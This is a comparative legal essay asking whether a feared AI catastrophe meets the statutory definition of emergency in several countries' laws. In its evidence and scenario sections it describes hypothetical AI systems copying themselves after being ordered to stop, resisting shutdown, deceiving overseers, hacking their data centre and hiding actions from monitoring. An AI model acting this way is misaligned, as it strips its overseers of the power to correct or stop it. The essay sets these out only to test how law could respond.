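# Whether an Anticipated AI Catastrophe Counts as an Emergency in Law

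## What emergency laws require before special powers can be used

An emergency statute is a general law that gives a government temporary special powers once a defined emergency exists. Legislators usually write such laws with floods, epidemics, wars and power failures in mind, but they use broad words because they cannot list every possible emergency in advance. AI developers, researchers and politicians now warn that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping human control. Whether a government could lawfully treat such a catastrophe as an emergency before it happens depends on how the statute defines "emergency".

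The definition matters because special powers depend on it. Normally, a government that wants to seize a building or forbid an activity must find a law that already allows it or persuade the legislature to pass one. Part 2 of the UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (CCA) lets ministers skip that step by making "emergency regulations". As enacted, the CCA allows these regulations to do anything that an Act of Parliament could do. They can confiscate or destroy property without compensation, stop people from travelling, create new offences and set aside other statutes. Formally, the monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister may make them alone if waiting for the monarch's order would cause serious delay.

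Ministers can make emergency regulations before Parliament votes on them, but the regulations lapse seven days after a minister lays them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. They lapse after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. Under the CCA, regulations also may not conscript anyone, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act 1998 or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. These rules limit what the regulations contain and how long they last, but ministers can make regulations only if the trigger is met. The trigger is the full set of conditions that a statute requires before anyone can use its emergency powers, including its definition of emergency.

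The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for public views, records that ministers have never used Part 2 and have typically relied on emergency laws for particular sectors, such as energy or water. It also asks respondents whether the CCA's definition of emergency matches their own understanding of the word. Because Part 2 has never been used, British courts have had no emergency regulations under it to review, and no ruling from any country on an anticipated AI catastrophe has come to light. Whether such a catastrophe would qualify must therefore be argued from the wording of the law and from comparison with older dangers.

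### The five parts of a trigger

Emergency laws differ between countries, but the typical test for using special powers has five parts: an event or situation, a kind and scale of harm, a time requirement, a requirement that the powers be a last resort, and a standard for what the decision-maker must believe. The example of a town on a river shows how each part works.

There must first be an event or situation to call an emergency. A river bursting its banks is plainly an event. "Situation" is a looser word that could also cover a cracked dam above a town that has not yet flooded. The cracked dam is a standing danger, meaning one that exists now and could cause harm later, and an inspector can examine the crack. A planner's worry that the region will see bigger floods in thirty years is different, because there is nothing yet to inspect and the rain has not fallen. Much of the legal argument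 about AI concerns whether a dangerous model is more like the cracked dam or the planner's worry.

The threatened harm must also be of a listed kind and large enough. The lists usually include deaths, injuries, homelessness and the loss of water or power. The harm must typically be "serious" or something similar, which covers a thousand ruined homes but not three wet cellars. The feared AI outcomes should meet both requirements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI catastrophe" for loss of life, injury or property damage on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Hardly anyone would dispute that harm of that size was serious if it came about, but people do dispute whether it is coming.

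The law requires a future harm to be close enough in time, or certain enough, to justify special powers. Lawyers call this imminence, and the CCA expresses it by requiring that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". A flood that has already reached the high street satisfies any statute, and a forecast that the river will top the flood wall tonight very probably does too. It is much harder to tell whether an engineer's estimate that the wall has a one-in-fifty chance of failing in any given year meets the requirement, even though the estimate describes a real danger and may be correct.

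Under the last-resort condition, ministers can use special powers only if ordinary law is too slow or too weak. Even a flood expected tonight may not justify them if the police and the council can clear the riverside streets under ordinary law. The condition is less strict than its name suggests, at least in Britain. Under the CCA, ministers need not wait for ordinary law to fail; it is enough that relying on it would risk serious delay, or that it "might be insufficiently effective". For example, if the council had to give landowners two weeks' notice before opening a sluice gate, ministers could use special powers to avoid the delay. The condition could turn out to be easier to meet for AI than for floods, because fewer ordinary powers exist. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued in September 2026 that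 the government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown.

The last part is a belief standard, the state of mind that the decision-maker must have before using the power. Statutes don't demand proof because nobody can prove at six in the evening that a river will top the flood wall at midnight, and a law that required it would be no use until the town had flooded. The CCA requires ministers to be "satisfied" that the conditions hold, while other statutes require a belief on "reasonable grounds". A minister who relies on the flood service's forecast meets both standards, but one who acts on a rumour might sincerely be satisfied without having reasonable grounds. How differently the courts would treat the two phrases in practice is a question of case law.

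All five parts must be met at the same time. A cracked dam that could flood a city is a grave danger, but it probably doesn't justify emergency powers if the water company can safely drain it within days under its existing licence.

Officials sometimes count the conditions differently. The Cabinet Office describes a "triple lock" on the CCA, which requires that an emergency exists or is about to, that the measures are necessary and urgent, and that the regulations are appropriate and proportionate. Proportionality applies to what ministers put in the regulations. It can stop them from evacuating a whole county because one street may flood, but it does not help decide whether the rising river is an emergency.

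### What evidence of an AI danger looks like before harm

Over centuries, people have learned to recognize a coming flood from rain gauges and river levels. The evidence of a coming AI catastrophe would be less familiar. It comes in three kinds, each illustrated here with an example about an imaginary system, Model A.

- A capability finding is a test result or formal designation saying that a model could do serious harm if someone misused it or it ran out of control. *"In 19 of 20 trials, Model A found a way to shut down a simulated regional power grid."*
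- Concerning behaviour is something a model has actually done, in a test or in the world, that suggests it may act outside its instructions. *"When an engineer told Model A to stop, it copied itself to another server and carried on."*
- A developer warning is a statement by an AI company or its staff that their technology may cause catastrophe. *"The head of the company that makes Model A writes to the minister that the next version may be impossible to control."*

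These examples relate to the parts of a trigger in different ways. The grid result provides a good deal of evidence about the kind and scale of the possible harm, but none about whether or when anyone will attack a real grid. The copying is a dated, logged event, but it has hurt nobody. The letter is about a system that does not exist yet, and its weight depends on what the writer knows and why they wrote it.

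In practice the three would probably arrive mixed together. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an AI company uses its newest system to speed up its own research and then loses control of the process. Before that happens, tests show that the system is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find new weaknesses in the software that contains it. In its daily work it sometimes takes steps towards hacking its own data centre, although the attempts seem to have no purpose and it otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant. The evaluators do not think they could tell if it were lying. A few employees are alarmed about national security but do not know whom in government to contact, so the developer warning never reaches anyone with the power to act on it.

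The scenario is fictional and is presented as plausible, with no probability given. It is useful here because a minister who had all this information still could not point to anyone who had been injured.

### Why the question comes up before any harm

For most disasters, it does not matter much legally if emergency powers come late. A government that waits until a river floods the streets has acted too late for people in the houses nearest the river, but the state survives the flood and can still evacuate people farther away, requisition boats and rebuild.

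Some of the AI outcomes that people fear would leave no second chance to respond. In the scenario of Wasil and colleagues, the system learns to copy itself, resist being shut down and persuade people to help it, and after a certain point the developer can no longer stop the process. Theft could also put a dangerous model beyond its developer's control. Anyone with a copy of a model's "weights", the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run it on suitable machines anywhere, and an order to the company that made it would not affect a stolen copy. Wasil and colleagues warn that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. They add that scientists may not agree that the danger is real until it is very close. If they are right, a statute that requires damage or scientific consensus before special powers can be used may make those powers available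 too late to be useful.

Ordinary legislation may be a better way than emergency law to prevent an AI catastrophe, because it allows debate and time to correct mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compare building codes, which make fires less likely, with fire escapes, which limit the loss once a building is alight. They want AI developers to test models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and to commit in advance to particular safety measures once a model crosses a threshold. These precautions resemble a building code, and a government can require them without emergency powers. But the rules help only if they are in place before the dangerous model appears. Emergency powers come into question when such rules are missing or have failed and the catastrophe has not yet begun.

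Letting a government act earlier also means letting it act on weaker evidence. Because the powers include taking property without payment before Parliament has voted, not every alarming forecast should be enough to give them to ministers.

Politicians drafting emergency powers specifically for AI have run into the same difficulty. Labour MP Alex Sobel told a debate in June 2026 that he wanted a last-resort shutdown power for when things go wrong or "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) is narrower. It requires the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has already caused or contributed to a "security or operational compromise" of a network, and that this compromise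 poses a catastrophic risk. On that wording, the minister could act before a catastrophe, but a capability finding or developer warning alone would not be enough.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, goes further in allowing early action. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, such incidents could include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitoring, even if nobody had been harmed. General emergency statutes do not list such conduct, so a government relying on one would have to show that the conduct was covered by a term like "event" or "situation".

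### Meeting the definition and having a useful power

Public argument about AI emergencies tends to confuse whether the facts meet the legal definition of an emergency with whether the resulting powers could stop an AI system. According to the subtitle of Klaassen and Frazier's 2026 article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, lawmakers have left unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Only the question of when a shutdown would be justified is close to the question of legal definition.

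The British government's answer to the peers who wanted a shutdown power shows how easily discussion shifts from whether there is an emergency to whether a power would work. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said in September 2026, according to LBC, adding that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This may well be true. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, who says that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason, for *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the US government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the American bill to solve such problems immediately. But these objections are about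 whether a power would be useful, and a situation can be an emergency even if no available power would stop it.

Whether an event meets the legal definition of an emergency is a separate question from whether emergency powers would work against it. Suppose thieves are running a stolen model on servers abroad and using it to attack British hospitals. The CCA expressly allows for the event or situation to be outside the United Kingdom, so the definition could well cover the attack. But the regulations must specify the parts or regions of the United Kingdom in relation to which they have effect, and a British order would be of little use against a foreign server. Now suppose that a dangerous model exists only in one data centre outside Leeds, that its owner keeps it secure, and that the only evidence against it is a test result. An order to cut the electricity would work within minutes, but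 it is far less certain that ministers could lawfully give that order, because they would first have to show that an emergency exists or is about to occur.

Emergency regulations can prohibit specified activities and do anything else an Act of Parliament could do, which on the face of it includes ordering a data centre to close. Britain may therefore have a legal means of switching off a dangerous AI system, although it is commonly said to have none. Sobel told the same debate that there is "no big red button" for a data centre, and he is right that no minister has a standing power made for the purpose. Ministers could use emergency regulations instead, but only if the danger met the statute's definition of an emergency, which it may not.

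Ministers must be satisfied that special measures are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency, and it is hard to call a measure necessary if it would achieve nothing. An order to shut down an AI model could fail this test if it had no chance of working. Other measures, such as protecting hospital networks or taking vulnerable systems offline, might still pass, and the danger would still be an emergency even if the model itself could not be shut down.

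## How emergency statutes treat harm that has not yet happened

The emergency laws of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States all let governments act before anyone is hurt. They differ in what must already exist when the government acts, and in how close or how probable the harm must be. Much of the difference depends on words such as "threatens", "imminent", "likely" and "may". The choice of word seldom matters for a flood, because a river about to burst its banks fits all of them. But it could determine whether a government can use emergency powers over an AI model that has shown a dangerous capability in a test and has not yet harmed anyone.

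### The United Kingdom

Under section 19 of the CCA, an emergency is an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. An emergency can therefore exist before any damage occurs. Under section 21, ministers can make emergency regulations if an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", so they can also act before the emergency itself begins. The current text of section 21 still has this wording.

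On a natural reading, the cracked dam above the town is a situation that threatens lives, so an emergency is already occurring even though the town has not flooded. Ministers do not have to show that anything is "about to occur". If the dam is sound but a violent storm due tonight will probably crack it, the dam threatens nobody yet, but a situation that threatens lives is about to occur, and ministers could act on that ground instead. They could not act merely because such a storm is likely at some point in the next thirty years.

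The same choice arises with Model A, the imaginary system that shut down a simulated power grid in 19 of 20 trials. If the existence of such a model is a situation that threatens serious damage, the emergency is occurring now, and ministers need not show when an attack will come. If the model is only a tool that someone might use in a future emergency, ministers must show that the attack is about to occur, and the test result is not evidence of that. The CCA does not define "situation", "threatens" or "about to occur", so the text allows either reading.

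Under section 19, an event or situation threatens human welfare "only if it involves, causes or may cause" one of eight harms, including death. The possibility of such a harm is necessary but not sufficient for an emergency. The event or situation must also threaten serious damage in the United Kingdom, one of its four nations or an English region. A firework display, for example, may cause a death, but it is not an emergency because it does not meet these further conditions.

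Four of the eight harms are to people or their belongings: death, illness or injury, the loss of a home, and damage to property. The other four are breakdowns in essential supplies (money, food, water, energy and fuel), communications, transport and health care.

Two more apply to the environment: biological, chemical or radioactive contamination, and disruption or destruction of plant or animal life. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), which are official guidance, not law, confirm that these lists are exhaustive.

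The lists limit which harms count but not what causes them, so a loss of electricity is treated the same whether a storm, a criminal or a malfunctioning AI system causes it. The 2004 definition can therefore cover harm from AI even if nobody foresaw the technology. But a model that escapes its developer's control would not create an emergency under this part of the definition unless its escape threatened one of the listed harms. A model that rigged an election might not create one either. The Cabinet Office notes that regulations can protect banks and Parliament once there is an emergency, but that disruption of their activities does not necessarily amount to one.

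With the approval of both Houses, the Secretary of State can add disruption of another "supply, system, facility or service" to the list of human welfare harms, which could include cloud computing. Part 1 of the CCA, which deals with planning by councils, emergency services and other local bodies, contains a broader power. A minister can order, also with both Houses' approval, that a whole class of event or situation counts as an emergency. A minister could therefore classify a certain kind of AI incident as an emergency for planning purposes. Part 2, which contains the emergency powers, has no equivalent provision, so the same order would not make those powers available.

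The two parts also describe timing differently. Local bodies must have arrangements to warn the public if an emergency "is likely to occur", whereas ministers can make emergency regulations for a future emergency only if it is "about to occur". Lawyers usually assume that different phrases in the same Act have different meanings, which suggests that a likely emergency is not enough for Part 2 unless it is also close. According to the Cabinet Office, the government could use the Emergency Powers Act 1920 only if there was, or was about to be, interference with food, water, fuel, light or transport that deprived people of the "essentials of life". The 2004 Act greatly widened the range of harms but kept a similar limit on time.

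The need for regulations must also be urgent. Even if Model A already counts as an emergency, ministers must explain why they can't wait for Parliament to pass a law. That may be difficult if the danger has been known for months, because Parliament can legislate quickly, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week. But even a few days might be too long if someone is about to release the model. According to the Cabinet Office's call for views, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended that the government consider using Part 2 as a stopgap early in a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass a more specific law. An AI danger could call for the same sequence, with a short order to keep the model where it is, followed by legislation.

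The regulations must also be necessary, and the explanatory notes describe a presumption against making them where existing law is adequate. But the risk of "serious delay" is enough to overcome that presumption. Section 20 defines this as a delay that "might" cause serious damage or seriously obstruct its prevention.

Finally, whoever makes the regulations must begin them with a statement that specifies the nature of the emergency, so a minister would have to decide what the emergency is. "A model capable of disabling the power grid exists and is not secure" describes a situation that is already occurring. "Criminals are preparing to use the model against the grid" describes an attack that may be about to occur. A statement that AI might one day become uncontrollable would describe neither, and would be easy to challenge in court.

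### Canada

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) is narrower because it restricts the causes of an emergency as well as the harm. Every declaration requires a "national emergency", defined as an "urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature" that either seriously endangers the lives, health or safety of Canadians on a scale or in a way that exceeds the capacity or authority of a province, or seriously threatens the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. In both cases, the situation must be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. Britain's last-resort condition is less strict, requiring only that existing law "might be insufficiently effective".

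The word "temporary" could be hard to apply to AI risks. Floods recede and epidemics usually fade, but a model that can help design a weapon today will still be able to next year, and nobody can reliably recall a leaked copy. The government's best answer is probably to define the emergency as a short period, such as the weeks hospitals need to fix a software flaw that a model can exploit.

The situation must then fit a category. A public welfare emergency must come from a "real or imminent" fire, flood, drought, storm, earthquake or other natural phenomenon, from disease, or from "accident or pollution". It must also be one that "results or may result" in danger to life or property, social disruption or a breakdown in essential supplies. As in Britain, the cause can be imminent and the harm merely possible, but Canada's statute puts both kinds of anticipation in the definition of the emergency.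 Canada's cabinet (formally the "Governor in Council") must believe on reasonable grounds that an emergency "exists", and an imminent flood meets that test because the definition counts it as an existing emergency.

None of these causes mentions technology. A model's escape through a badly configured server might be an "accident", but a criminal's use of a model to attack a power station is not. If the feared outcome is an engineered epidemic, the government can rely on "disease" regardless of who or what designed the germ. In each case, a specific event must have occurred or be imminent. A finding about a model's capabilities would probably not be enough on its own, because it shows what the model could do, not that an accident or outbreak is imminent.

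The Act has a separate category for public order emergencies, which arise from "threats to the security of Canada", a term defined in the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1984). The definition covers espionage and sabotage; harmful foreign influence that is secret, deceptive or threatening; serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective; and attempts to undermine or overthrow the system of government by unlawful means. It does not use the word "imminent", and it includes activities "directed toward or in support of" several of these things, so preparations can count before any violence occurs.

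The law's categories of threat cover some AI dangers but hardly apply to others. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights is committing espionage, and if the theft were grave enough to be a national emergency, the cabinet could act before anyone used the model. It is much less clear that software can commit sabotage or pursue an ideological objective when no person directs it. The law's drafters were thinking of spies and terrorists, and a system that copies itself to other computers because of a flaw in its training might do just as much damage without fitting any of the categories.

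The category also determines what the government can do, and the powers are a poor match for AI:

- In a public welfare emergency, the cabinet can order evacuations, restrict travel, requisition property and regulate the distribution of essential goods and services. It has no general power to forbid an activity, although it could take over a data centre.
- In a public order emergency, it can prohibit "the use of specified property", according to the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act*. That would appear to cover an order not to use a named data centre.
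- In an international emergency, it can control "any specified industry or service", including its equipment. But this category requires an emergency that involves another country and arises from intimidation, coercion or the real or imminent use of serious force or violence.

The power over industry has a further limit, which is that the cabinet may not use it to control the publication or communication of information. A developer whom the government had ordered not to post its model's weights online could argue that weights are information. More awkwardly, a home-grown AI accident fits best under public welfare, where the cabinet has the least direct means of stopping it. (A fourth category, for war, adds little here.)

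### Australia

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *National Emergency Declaration Act 2020* (2020), an official compilation of the law as of July 2023, does not define "emergency". The Governor-General can declare a national emergency if the Prime Minister is satisfied that one "has recently occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur", in Australia or abroad. The emergency must also have caused, be causing or be "likely to cause" nationally significant harm in Australia or its offshore waters. Nationally significant harm means harm to people's life or health, animals, plants, property or the environment, or disruption to an essential service, that has a significant national impact because of its scale or consequences.

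"Likely to occur" is looser than "about to occur" because it sets no date. An emergency that will probably happen in two years is likely but not about to occur. The phrase may also be stricter, because "likely" appears to require a certain probability, and some of the AI dangers that people most fear are improbable in any given month. One could fairly say that an unstable model with a one-in-fifty chance of causing a disaster this year "threatens" serious damage, as the British definition requires, without thinking the disaster likely. Whether such a model met the "likely" test would depend largely on whether a court took the word to mean more probable than not or only a real chance.

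The Act also sets a stricter test for extending a declaration than for making one. A declaration can last three months at most, and to extend it, the Prime Minister must be satisfied that the emergency "has recently occurred or is occurring". The words "likely to occur", which appear in the test for a first declaration, are missing from the test for extending or otherwise changing one. An expected cyclone will have arrived or moved away well before the three months are up, but a dangerous AI model could remain dangerous for years without incident. The government might then argue that the danger itself was an emergency already occurring, or it might make a fresh declaration, which the Act does not expressly forbid. A court could see a fresh declaration as a way of evading the stricter test.

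Australia's national emergency declarations were intended partly to allow early action. The Parliament of Australia's *National Emergency Declaration (Consequential Amendments) Bill 2020 Explanatory Memorandum* (2020) repeats a royal commission's view that a declaration would put the government "on the front foot before a disaster occurs". The commission was dealing with natural disasters, but the memorandum also mentions human-caused ones, including chemical incidents, terrorism and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster would seem to fit that list. The Attorney-General's *National Emergency (2022 New South Wales Floods) Declaration 2022 Explanatory Statement* (2022) sets out the same test for a declaration, but the floods had already begun by then, so the case does not show how certain a future emergency must be.

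An Australian emergency declaration gives the government powers but does not itself stop anything. It lets ministers relax paperwork requirements, such as rules about signatures and written reports, and lets the Prime Minister demand information from government departments and certain others. It also opens up or simplifies powers in many other laws. For example, aircraft may land during a curfew at Sydney Airport, and officials may use someone else's patented invention more easily. The Parliament of Australia explains that the aim was to spare each decision-maker from having to establish the emergency separately, not to duplicate existing powers.

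A few items on the list could be relevant to AI. Section 35AB of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 concerns government intervention in serious cyber incidents. Others let ministers restrict the use of radio transmitters and require telecommunications companies to help. None of them is a general power to stop a company from training or running a model, so a government that wanted to do that would need another power, perhaps under the emergency law of the state where the data centre is.

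### New Zealand

New Zealand's Civil Defence Emergency Management Act 2002 is loosely worded and includes a power to stop activities. It defines an emergency as a situation that results from "any happening, whether natural or otherwise", with an expressly open list of examples that includes earthquakes, epidemics and "technological failure". The situation must be one that causes or "may" cause loss of life, injury, illness or distress, or that endangers public safety or property. It must also be too much for the emergency services or otherwise need a significant, co-ordinated response. The minister can declare a national emergency if it "appears" that one has occurred or "may occur" and that it will probably be beyond the resources of local civil defence groups.

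"Technological failure" covers less AI-related harm than one might expect. A model that writes an attack program at a criminal's request has not failed in a technical sense, because it has followed its instructions. A model that continues after an order to stop is a better example of failure. A government would do better to rely on "any happening", which could cover the theft or release of a model. Even this phrase requires something to have happened, or at least to be possible in the near future, so it would be hard to apply to a developer's warning about a system it has not yet built.

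During a state of emergency under New Zealand's 2002 Act, officials can direct any person to stop an activity that may cause or substantially contribute to an emergency. On its face, this power would cover running a dangerous AI model. The main limit is that a declaration lapses after seven days unless the authorities extend it. Governments have been trying to replace the Act, first with a bill in 2023 and then with a new proposal, so its wording may not be a reliable guide to future law.

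### The United States

The best known of the American federal emergency statutes, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, does not define an emergency. It lets the president declare one, but the declaration only makes available powers found in other laws. Well over a hundred provisions contain such powers, and the president must say which of them he intends to use. A president could therefore declare an emergency over AI today without meeting a statutory definition, but he would still have to satisfy the conditions of whichever other law he chose.

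Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) more than any other emergency statute. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with its source wholly or substantially outside the United States. The law does not require the threat to be imminent or to have caused any harm yet. In August 2023 President Biden used IEEPA to declare an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI, and to restrict American investment in them. That order was about military rivalry with China, not models escaping control, but it shows that a president can treat AI capabilities as an emergency before they have done any damage.

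IEEPA requires a threat to have a foreign source, which is a serious obstacle to using it against AI because many of the most powerful models are American. A model that a Californian company builds and runs in Texas would not ordinarily qualify, however dangerous it was. IEEPA also works mainly by blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. The president could use it to cut off a foreign customer or freeze a foreign laboratory's assets, but it provides no obvious way to shut down a domestic data centre.

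The language of two other laws could easily cover an anticipated catastrophe. Under the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, an emergency includes any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, goes further by letting the health secretary act on a "credible risk" that a disease or other threat to health may become an emergency. Evidence that a model could help someone make a new virus might well meet that test, even if nobody had tried to make one.

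Neither the Stafford Act nor the PREP Act lets officials stop an activity they consider dangerous. A Stafford Act declaration brings money, staff and supplies, usually at a governor's request. A PREP Act declaration protects the makers and users of vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures from lawsuits. Congress could word both laws broadly because the consequences of a false alarm are modest. If the feared virus never appears, the government has encouraged some unnecessary vaccine research, which is much less serious than closing a company by mistake.

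### What the words measure

These phrases can be only partly ranked from strict to loose, with "imminent" at one end and "may" at the other, because they concern different things. "Imminent" and "about to" are mainly about time, although courts disagree on how rigidly to read "imminent". "Likely" is about probability, while "may" requires only a possibility. "Threatens" can be about time, probability and possibility, so a British minister has more room for argument than "about to occur" suggests.

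It also matters whether a word such as "imminent" or "likely" applies to the emergency itself or to the harm it causes. In Canada, the accident must be real or imminent, but the harm need only be possible. In Australia, both the emergency and the harm can be merely likely. In Britain, "about to occur" applies to the emergency and not to the damage, so the phrase does not require ministers to wait until people are about to die, although the Act's requirement of urgency may lead to a similar result in practice.

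Suppose the grid test on Model A is the only evidence, the model is in its developer's own data centre, and nobody is known to be planning an attack. New Zealand's "may occur" test is probably the easiest to meet, provided the minister can point to a "happening". Britain's test depends on whether the model itself is a threatening situation. Australia's requires a judgement about how likely an attack is, and Canada's public welfare category would probably not apply. In the United States, the president could declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, but would struggle to find a power in these statutes to shut down an American model.

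The table below compares each law's test by the five parts of a trigger. The Stafford Act and the PREP Act give no power to halt an activity. The National Emergencies Act and Australia's 2020 Act give no such power directly and depend on powers in other laws.

| Law | Event or situation | Harm | Time | Last resort | Belief standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: CCA, Part 2 | Any event or situation, at home or abroad; war; terrorism | Serious damage to human welfare or the environment (listed kinds only), or to national security | Emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur"; damage may still be only a threat | Regulations necessary and urgent; enough that existing law risks serious delay or "might be insufficiently effective" | Monarch (on advice) or senior minister "satisfied" |
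| Canada: public welfare emergency | Natural phenomenon, disease, accident or pollution | Danger to life or property, social disruption or loss of essential supplies, grave enough to be a national emergency | Cause "real or imminent"; harm "may result" | No other Canadian law effective; usually also beyond a province's capacity or authority | Cabinet believes "on reasonable grounds" |
| Canada: public order emergency | Espionage, sabotage, harmful foreign influence, political violence or subversion | Grave enough to be a national emergency | Emergency must exist; preparations can count | Same as for public welfare | Cabinet believes "on reasonable grounds" |
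| Australia: 2020 Act | "Emergency", undefined, at home or abroad | Nationally significant harm of a listed kind | Emergency and harm can both be "likely"; an extension needs a recent or current emergency | None expressly; declaration must be desirable for emergency management | Prime Minister "satisfied" |
| New Zealand: 2002 Act | Any happening, including "technological failure" | Death, injury, illness, distress, or danger to public safety or property | Emergency "may occur"; harm "may" follow | Beyond the emergency services, or needing a significant co-ordinated response | "Appears" to the minister |
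| US: National Emergencies Act | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | None | President's declaration |
| US: IEEPA | "Unusual and extraordinary threat" with a substantially foreign source | To national security, foreign policy or the economy | A threat is enough | None | President's declaration |
| US: Stafford Act (emergency) | Any occasion that calls for federal help | To lives, property, public health or safety, or a catastrophe | "Threat of a catastrophe" is enough | Federal help needed to supplement state and local efforts | President's determination |
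| US: PREP Act | Disease or other threat to health | Public health emergency | "Credible risk" of a future emergency | None | Health secretary's determination |

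## The case that a dangerous AI system can already be an emergency

A government that has a worrying test result but no suspect can argue that the model itself is already an emergency. The government would not have to show when an attack would happen, so this is the most promising argument for anyone who thinks existing law covers a dangerous AI system.

### The argument in steps

Take Model A again, and suppose that security inspectors have found that outsiders could break into the server that holds it. Under the CCA, the argument goes like this:

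1. An emergency can be a "situation" as well as an event. A situation is a state of affairs, so there need not have been an incident.
2. A model that can shut down a power grid, on a server that outsiders can break into, is a state of affairs that exists now.
3. That state of affairs "may cause" several of the harms on the CCA's list, including the loss of electricity and of lives that depend on it.
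4. It also threatens serious damage, because a long blackout would be serious and nothing reliable stands between the model and a person who wants to cause one.
5. An emergency is therefore already occurring, and ministers need not show that an attack is "about to occur".
6. Securing the server is necessary and urgent, because thieves could copy the model tonight and ministers have no ordinary power that would work in time.

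If all six steps hold, ministers can make emergency regulations even though the model has hurt nobody. Steps 1 and 3 come almost directly from the text of the Act, and step 6 is mainly a question of fact. Steps 2 and 4 are the easiest to dispute.

The situation in step 2 seems to include the model, where it is, who can get at it and how well its safeguards work. This is the best answer to the objection that a model is an object, like a rifle in a cupboard, and that an object is not a situation. The danger from a rifle also depends on whether the cupboard is locked and who lives in the house. But if the safeguards are part of the situation, a capability finding is not enough on its own, because it shows only how much damage the model could do. The minister also needs something like the inspectors' report on the server.

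Step 4 depends on what "threatens" means. In ordinary English, a leaning chimney threatens the house next door even if nobody knows when it will fall. If the CCA uses the word in that sense, a dangerous condition with nothing to hold it back is enough. But people also say that a storm threatens the coast when they mean it is approaching, and in that sense an unused model does not yet threaten anyone.

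The phrase "event or situation" gives the first reading some support. Courts usually assume that each word in a statute adds something, and "situation" would add little if every emergency had to start with an incident. The phrase therefore shows that an emergency can exist without an incident. It doesn't show that one can exist without harm, because "situation" could refer only to conditions like a drought or a fuel shortage, which can build up without any single event but already leave people short of water or fuel. To show that harm isn't required, a government would have to rely on "threatens" and on how officials and courts have treated other standing dangers.

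### Standing dangers that governments have treated as emergencies

#### The dam above Whaley Bridge

Toddbrook Reservoir is above the small town of Whaley Bridge in Derbyshire. On the morning of 1 August 2019, after days of heavy rain, a concrete slab in its spillway (the channel that carries surplus water past the dam) collapsed into a hole that had opened underneath, and more slabs fell in during the day. In a review for the British government, *Toddbrook Reservoir Independent Review Report*, Balmforth (2020) estimated that the water had washed away about 800 tonnes of the embankment. The authorities declared a full-scale emergency and evacuated about 1,500 people as a precaution, though the dam ultimately held.

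The days after the rain best support the "situation" argument. *Emergency at Toddbrook Reservoir* (obiterj, 2019), a legal blog post that collected the official updates, says the following weekend was mostly warm and dry. Yet on 6 August the police still described a significant threat to life, and residents did not go home until the next day. By then the emergency was the condition of the dam. Engineers could inspect it and pump out the water behind it, but nobody could say whether or when it would give way.

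As a legal precedent, however, Toddbrook is weaker than it looks, because nobody used emergency regulations. Part 2 of the CCA played no role, as obiterj pointed out at the time. The response seems to have rested on these instead:

- Local bodies followed a joint plan of the kind that Part 1 of the CCA requires. Wilson (2020), in *Looking back at Toddbrook, twelve months on*, a post by an Environment Agency manager, recalls that a "multi-agency major incident plan" came into action after a severe flood warning.
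- The police closed roads and asked people to leave. More than 20 residents refused, and a deputy chief constable said that "no specific legislation" allowed officers to force them out.
- The reservoir's owner, a charity called the Canal & River Trust, had responsibility for the repairs. The Environment Agency's *Managing reservoir safety in England* (2019) explains that the agency would supervise them as regulator.

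The agency also had a stronger power. Section 16 of the UK's *Reservoirs Act 1975*, as enacted, lets the enforcement authority take whatever measures it considers proper at a large reservoir if the reservoir appears unsafe and people or property need immediate protection against an escape of water. The authority must first appoint a qualified engineer to advise it. It is unclear whether the agency used this power, and it may not have needed to, since the water was already going down. Balmforth's report does not settle the question because his terms of reference excluded the emergency response.

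Section 16 may support the argument better than the evacuation does. It is headed "Emergency powers" and applies before any water has escaped, so Parliament has at least once treated a standing danger as a reason for emergency action. But an opponent could draw the opposite lesson, because Parliament wrote a specific power for officials to deal with unsafe reservoirs before a flood, made an engineer part of the process, and has written nothing similar for unsafe AI models.

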